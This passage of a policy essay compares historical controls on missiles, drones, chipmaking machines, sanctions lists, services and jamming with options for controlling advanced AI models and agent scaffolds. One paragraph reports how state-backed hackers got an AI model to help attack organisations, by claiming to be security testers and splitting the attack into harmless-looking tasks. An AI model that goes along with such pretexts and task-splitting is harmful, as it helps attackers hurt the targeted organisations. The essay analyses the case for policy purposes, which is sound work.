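Building larger weapons still took more than free software. Russia had its own aerospace industry and the same access to open-source autopilots as everyone else, yet it bought the Shahed's design, kits and training from Iran, evidently preferring a working design and production method to developing its own. Leaked documents reportedly put the deal at about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, or roughly $290,000 each. At the earlier assumption of $100 per component, the electronics in each drone would have cost about $10,000. The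 rest paid for engines, airframes, warheads and Iran's profit as well as know-how, so the price of the know-how alone is unknown.

### What may stay scarce

The Shahed deal suggests the best argument that some form of control could work, which is that anyone can get the general code, but making it work well on a particular problem may take skills that few groups have. Frieder attributes the ARC result to many choices made together. The work included shrinking the model to fit on one card, rewriting the software that ran it and training it further on records of agents at work. A group without such engineers could download the same loop and do much worse.

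For software tasks, though, that advantage looks small and short-lived. In the survey, AI companies' own scaffolds are only 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of the best open ones. ARC entrants also had to publish their methods to win prizes. And an agent that writes software can run it immediately to check whether it works, so its user can improve the scaffold by quick trial and error.

Work outside the computer is different because it depends on physical tests. An agent designing a rocket engine needs results from a test stand, and each firing costs money and may destroy the engine. That makes records of earlier failures valuable, but their owners rarely publish them. A scaffold can give a model access to a test stand or a private archive only if the user already has one. Similarly, smuggled gyroscopes alone did not give Iraq a working guidance system.

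Developers of closed models can also withhold part of the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's adapted setup uses the model's reasoning as memory, but OpenAI keeps that reasoning hidden, so customers who lose access to the model lose the memory too. Users of open-weight models can save all of the model's reasoning.

American law already restricts expert help with weapons, even when everything the expert says is public. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral led a review of the failure, which involved the rocket's guidance unit, and sent its findings to China without a licence. In 2002 it agreed to a $20 million settlement, including money to be spent on compliance. Investigators could reconstruct that help because a known company gave it in meetings and a written report. They would have much less evidence if an engineer got similar advice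 from an open-weight model running on a private computer.

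## What has been controlled instead of parts, and did it work better?

Governments that could not keep a part scarce have tried refusing to sell finished weapons, cutting off particular buyers, restricting the machines and services that a product depends on, and making the weapons less effective. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines have held up best, because only one company makes those machines. Lists of forbidden buyers have raised Russia's costs, but new companies appear faster than officials can list them. Jamming made some satellite-guided weapons nearly useless in Ukraine, but weapon makers then began to adapt.

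### Finished weapons

The strictest category of the MTCR's control list begins at a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an account of how American officials chose those figures in 1983. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450–1,000 kg. The officials based the range on Korea, the most compact region where they expected such missiles to spread. They reasoned that a country unable to buy complete missiles or missile factories would have to assemble its own missiles from small parts, which is difficult.

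Controls on whole systems depend less on measurement and on preventing diversion than controls on parts do. A ten-metre missile is too large to mail and hard to pass off as a civil product, unless the buyer says it is a space launcher. But these controls do little to stop a country that can assemble the system itself or find another supplier.

The Condor-2, a missile Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, was well above the threshold. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, it was meant to carry 500 kg for 1,000 km, and more than 150 engineers and 20 companies from Western Europe worked on it. The MTCR brought many of those companies under export rules in 1987. A year later, American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, who later admitted illegally exporting 198 kg of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. One historian concludes that the case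 broke up the supply network. Argentina dismantled the project by 1993 without flying the missile.

Export controls were only part of the reason. Iraq, which had agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, stopped paying in 1989. Argentina's prices were rising by 40% a month, and one estimate put the cost of continuing alone at $6.6 billion or more. The United States also threatened to withhold credits and later offered advanced computers and nuclear technology. Egypt had another source in North Korea. The Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* reports that Egypt sent North Korea at least two Soviet Scuds to copy and received drawings and access to the production line in return.

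Drones have caused the longest dispute over the threshold, because the MTCR treats a large reusable drone like a missile. From 2017 onwards, the United States asked the other members to relax this rule, and then it acted alone. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) records that the United States moved certain drones slower than 800 km/h into the less strict category in 2020. In September 2025, the United States decided to review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. A former State Department official warned in 2018 that an exception for drones might later justify one for missiles with conventional warheads.

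Supporters of the change argue that American refusals created the competition. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Cole's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) puts the number of countries operating large armed drones at 48, up from three before 2011.

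But the MTCR explains less of this than its critics suggest. Turkey's best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far below the threshold, and Turkey belongs to the regime. An American company could have offered a similar drone without a presumption of denial. The argument fits China better, since it has reportedly exported drones above the threshold.

The threshold also misses the Shahed, which carries a warhead of roughly 50 kg for well over 1,000 km. Officials derived the limit from the weight of a primitive nuclear bomb, so it is a poor guide to the danger of a cheap weapon that armies fire by the hundred.

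The closest AI counterpart is a rule that applies to the finished model, whatever chips its developer used. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Just as a missile builder can trade payload for range, an AI developer can train a smaller model and use more computing on each answer, so a threshold based on training alone will miss some capable systems.

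### Buyers

Officials using sanctions lists and other end-use controls have to know who the buyer is, rather than find a measurable difference between dangerous and harmless parts. But a buyer can change its name much more easily than a factory can change its product.

In June 2022 the United States blacklisted Winninc Electronics, a Shenzhen company it accused of supplying Russia's arms industry, and seven months later it blacklisted another, AOOK Technology. The Wire China's *The Sanctions Sieve* (2023) found at least four unsanctioned companies directly linked to those two, many of them still shipping chips to Russia.

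The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* describes a longer-lived network that Emily Liu, a Chinese national, ran to supply Iran's military. The US Treasury sanctioned her and three of her companies in July 2017. Innovia, another company in the network, also dates from 2017, and Liu's brother-in-law founded Micro Device in 2024. The Treasury did not sanction either until October 2025, so a front company could operate for about one to eight years before being sanctioned.

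What matters is how the time it takes to list a company compares with the time it takes to replace it. If a front company trades for *L* months before officials list it, and the network then needs *R* months to set up another, the network loses a share

*R* / (*L* + *R*)

of its trading time. With 18 months of trading and one month of disruption (invented figures), the loss is about 5%. If officials list each company after three months and a replacement takes two, the loss is 40%. The Insider makes this case for rapid mass listings, because a new front company has to register, open bank accounts, sign contracts and clear goods through customs.

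The number of sellers makes such speed difficult. Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* summarises a New York Times analysis of nearly 800,000 shipments between 2022 and 2024. More than 6,000 companies sent almost $4 billion of restricted goods, averaging about $5,000 per shipment.

In 2024 BIS tried listing addresses. Many front companies in Hong Kong use agents, called company secretaries, who register businesses and lend them an office address. The first 16 addresses housed more than 1,400 companies, and American exporters now need a licence to send controlled goods to any of them. One agent moved to another building within a month of the listing. Another had left its room nine months before BIS listed the address, but it resigned as secretary for two clients about a month after the United States sanctioned them.

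The Bureau of Industry and Security has also written a rule that extends restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It applied the rule only briefly before suspending it in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Kharon, a sanctions research company, notes that the rule depends on ownership, not control. A company that a listed person controls could therefore escape it if a relative owns the company on paper. The Hong Kong researchers whose findings appear in ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) recommend sanctioning the people involved and blocking them from forming new companies. That would help with banks and exporters abroad, but Hong Kong's government enforces only UN sanctions.

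Trade sanctions have still had a measurable effect. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia's imports of a given product from a country that had banned its sale fell by 55%. Russia could buy elsewhere, so its total supply did not necessarily fall by that much. CEPII (2025), a French economic research institute, reports that prices of strategic products from countries without sanctions rose by 122%. If electronics make up 10% of a drone's cost, as assumed earlier, this increase adds about 12% to the drone's cost.

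Buyers of AI chips use the same methods. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips* describes newly created companies, with one transaction worth $103 million. The November 2026 rule on rented chips doesn't rely on a list of names. As Morrison Foerster explain, it applies to any customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it still covers a Chinese company's new subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile laboratory alike, and it still depends on the data centre finding out who the ultimate parent is.

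### Machines that make the part

MTCR members may sell a complete large missile on rare occasions, but they may never export a factory for making one, because the buyer could become a supplier. Controls on chipmaking machines follow the same reasoning. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, costs roughly $200 million and needs regular service. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

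These machines meet the conditions on makers and diversion about as well as any product could. Restricting them also relaxes the condition on measurement, because officials do not have to judge every chip that a factory might make. The restrictions have hurt China's chip production. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced an advanced processor for Huawei with older ASML machines, which have to print some layers in several passes. That method is slower and ruins more chips, which helps explain why Huawei makes so few AI processors.

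Delay weakened the control. The Netherlands and Japan did not restrict the best of the older machines until 2023, and Chinese factories stocked up. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

Stockpiling matters more for machines than for parts, because a machine that gets past export controls keeps making parts. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, the first deliveries included four large milling machines that could shape propellers for many submarines. American officials blamed the machines for making the Soviet fleet quieter, though Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before they arrived.

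A control on machines also gives the excluded country a strong reason to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, the control will have kept China from making chips with such a machine for more than a decade after the Dutch government first withheld one in 2019.

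### Services that a provider can switch off

The owner of a service can cut off a user long after the sale, so preventing diversion matters less. SpaceX did this with Starlink, its satellite internet network. By January 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine were using smuggled Starlink terminals, some of them on attack drones. In February, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service there to registered terminals, and Russian units lost their connections within days. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because volunteers had bought their terminals and nobody had yet registered them. Export controls could not have cut off the Russian units, because they already had the terminals.

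Cloud companies have the same power but often know less about their users. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft learned of this from the journalists. It said its privacy commitments prevented it from looking at the customer's files, so it examined its own business records. In September it disabled some of the unit's services, but by then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

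A company that runs its own AI model can read users' requests but may still misunderstand their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers claimed to be testing security for a legitimate company and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the pattern in September, spent ten days working out its extent, and banned the accounts as it found them.

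In that case, hosted access let Anthropic see the hackers' requests and stop them, which nobody could have done with an open-weight model. But Anthropic acted only after some of the break-ins had happened. It could not check the hackers' story against their contracts, and no provider can see the steps that a user runs on another company's model. Resellers and fraudulent accounts can also hide who is using a model.

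Stricter customer checks would catch more of these users. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Such checks work for a company that rents thousands of chips for months, but they work badly for someone who sends a few hundred questions. A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. Controlling AI through hosted services also gives private companies the power to cut off hospitals, newspapers or armies, sometimes on weak evidence.

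### Defence against the effect

The United States chose local jamming over degrading the GPS signal. Jamming doesn't require control over the supply of parts, because it doesn't matter who made the receiver or how the enemy got it. Russia has tested this approach the hardest.

Russia's jamming of GPS in Ukraine had a larger effect than any previous control on receivers. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. At an assumed $100,000 per shell, the cost of each hit rose from about $143,000 to $1.7 million.

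Ukraine has also used jamming and false signals against Russian drones. On 26 November 2024 its air force reported that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. Ukrainian forces shot down 76 and lost track of 95. The air force usually attributes such disappearances to electronic warfare, but some of the 95 may have been decoys that ran out of fuel.

Both sides then changed their weapons. American suppliers gave Ukraine glide bombs with seekers that home in on jammers. Russian factories replaced four-element antennas with 8- or 16-element versions. In principle, an antenna with *n* elements can block *n* − 1 separate jammers, so a defender who once needed four jammers in view of the drone may now need 16. Small drones began using optical fibre and onboard vision, which jamming does not affect. The defender therefore has to keep buying new equipment.

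Jamming also harms bystanders. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because interference prevented its aircraft from using the airport's satellite-based approach.

Air defence works against a weapon however it navigates, but its quality varies. An analyst at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies the arms trade, judged that imported weapons had been critical to limiting damage from Iranian attacks around the Gulf in 2026. Iran's own Russian-supplied air defences seemed to have done little. The main weakness of air defence is its price. In round figures, shooting down $25 million of drones (500 at $50,000 each) with $4 million missiles would cost $2 billion. Ukraine has therefore turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

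### Preparing for AI capabilities to spread

Some researchers propose a similar approach to AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting a capability becomes less feasible as more developers acquire it, so society should also learn to avoid, withstand and repair the harm. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and urged governments to use that time to adapt instead of trying to prevent the spread.

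The length of that period depends on how the capability spreads. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the computing needed halves every eight months, the rate estimated earlier. The cost falls to $1 million after

8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

But if another developer publishes a comparable model, everyone else can skip the training. In the cyber case described earlier, that took five months.

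In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the time by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. The model found thousands of serious flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, and fewer than 1% had been completely repaired at the time of the announcement.

A software fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. A five-month buffer therefore mainly helps organisations that can update quickly. Governments could effectively lengthen the buffer by paying to maintain widely used free software and by replacing old hospital systems before a dangerous model appears.

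Preparation needs no agreement among suppliers and works against capabilities that nobody thought to control. But defenders must cover many targets, while an attacker needs only one. Preparation also helps less against biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to prepare.

### Can these measures stand alone?

Defenders of component controls object that all these alternatives work better when some part is still scarce. A ban on complete missiles achieves little if the guidance set and engine are freely available. Jamming works for longer if the enemy cannot easily buy good antennas. Restrictions on chipmaking machines would matter much less if China could import unlimited finished AI chips. Preparation takes time, which chip controls or withheld weights may provide.

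The objection is convincing for data-centre chips, where controls on machines, chips and rented computing each close a gap that the others leave. It is weaker for civil satellite receivers, because jamming works without any control on them, though it costs money and requires an army in the area. For agent scaffolding and published weights there is even less choice, because no control on the component remains for other measures to complement. Hosted access can protect only models whose weights developers have not released, and defence has to deal with the rest.
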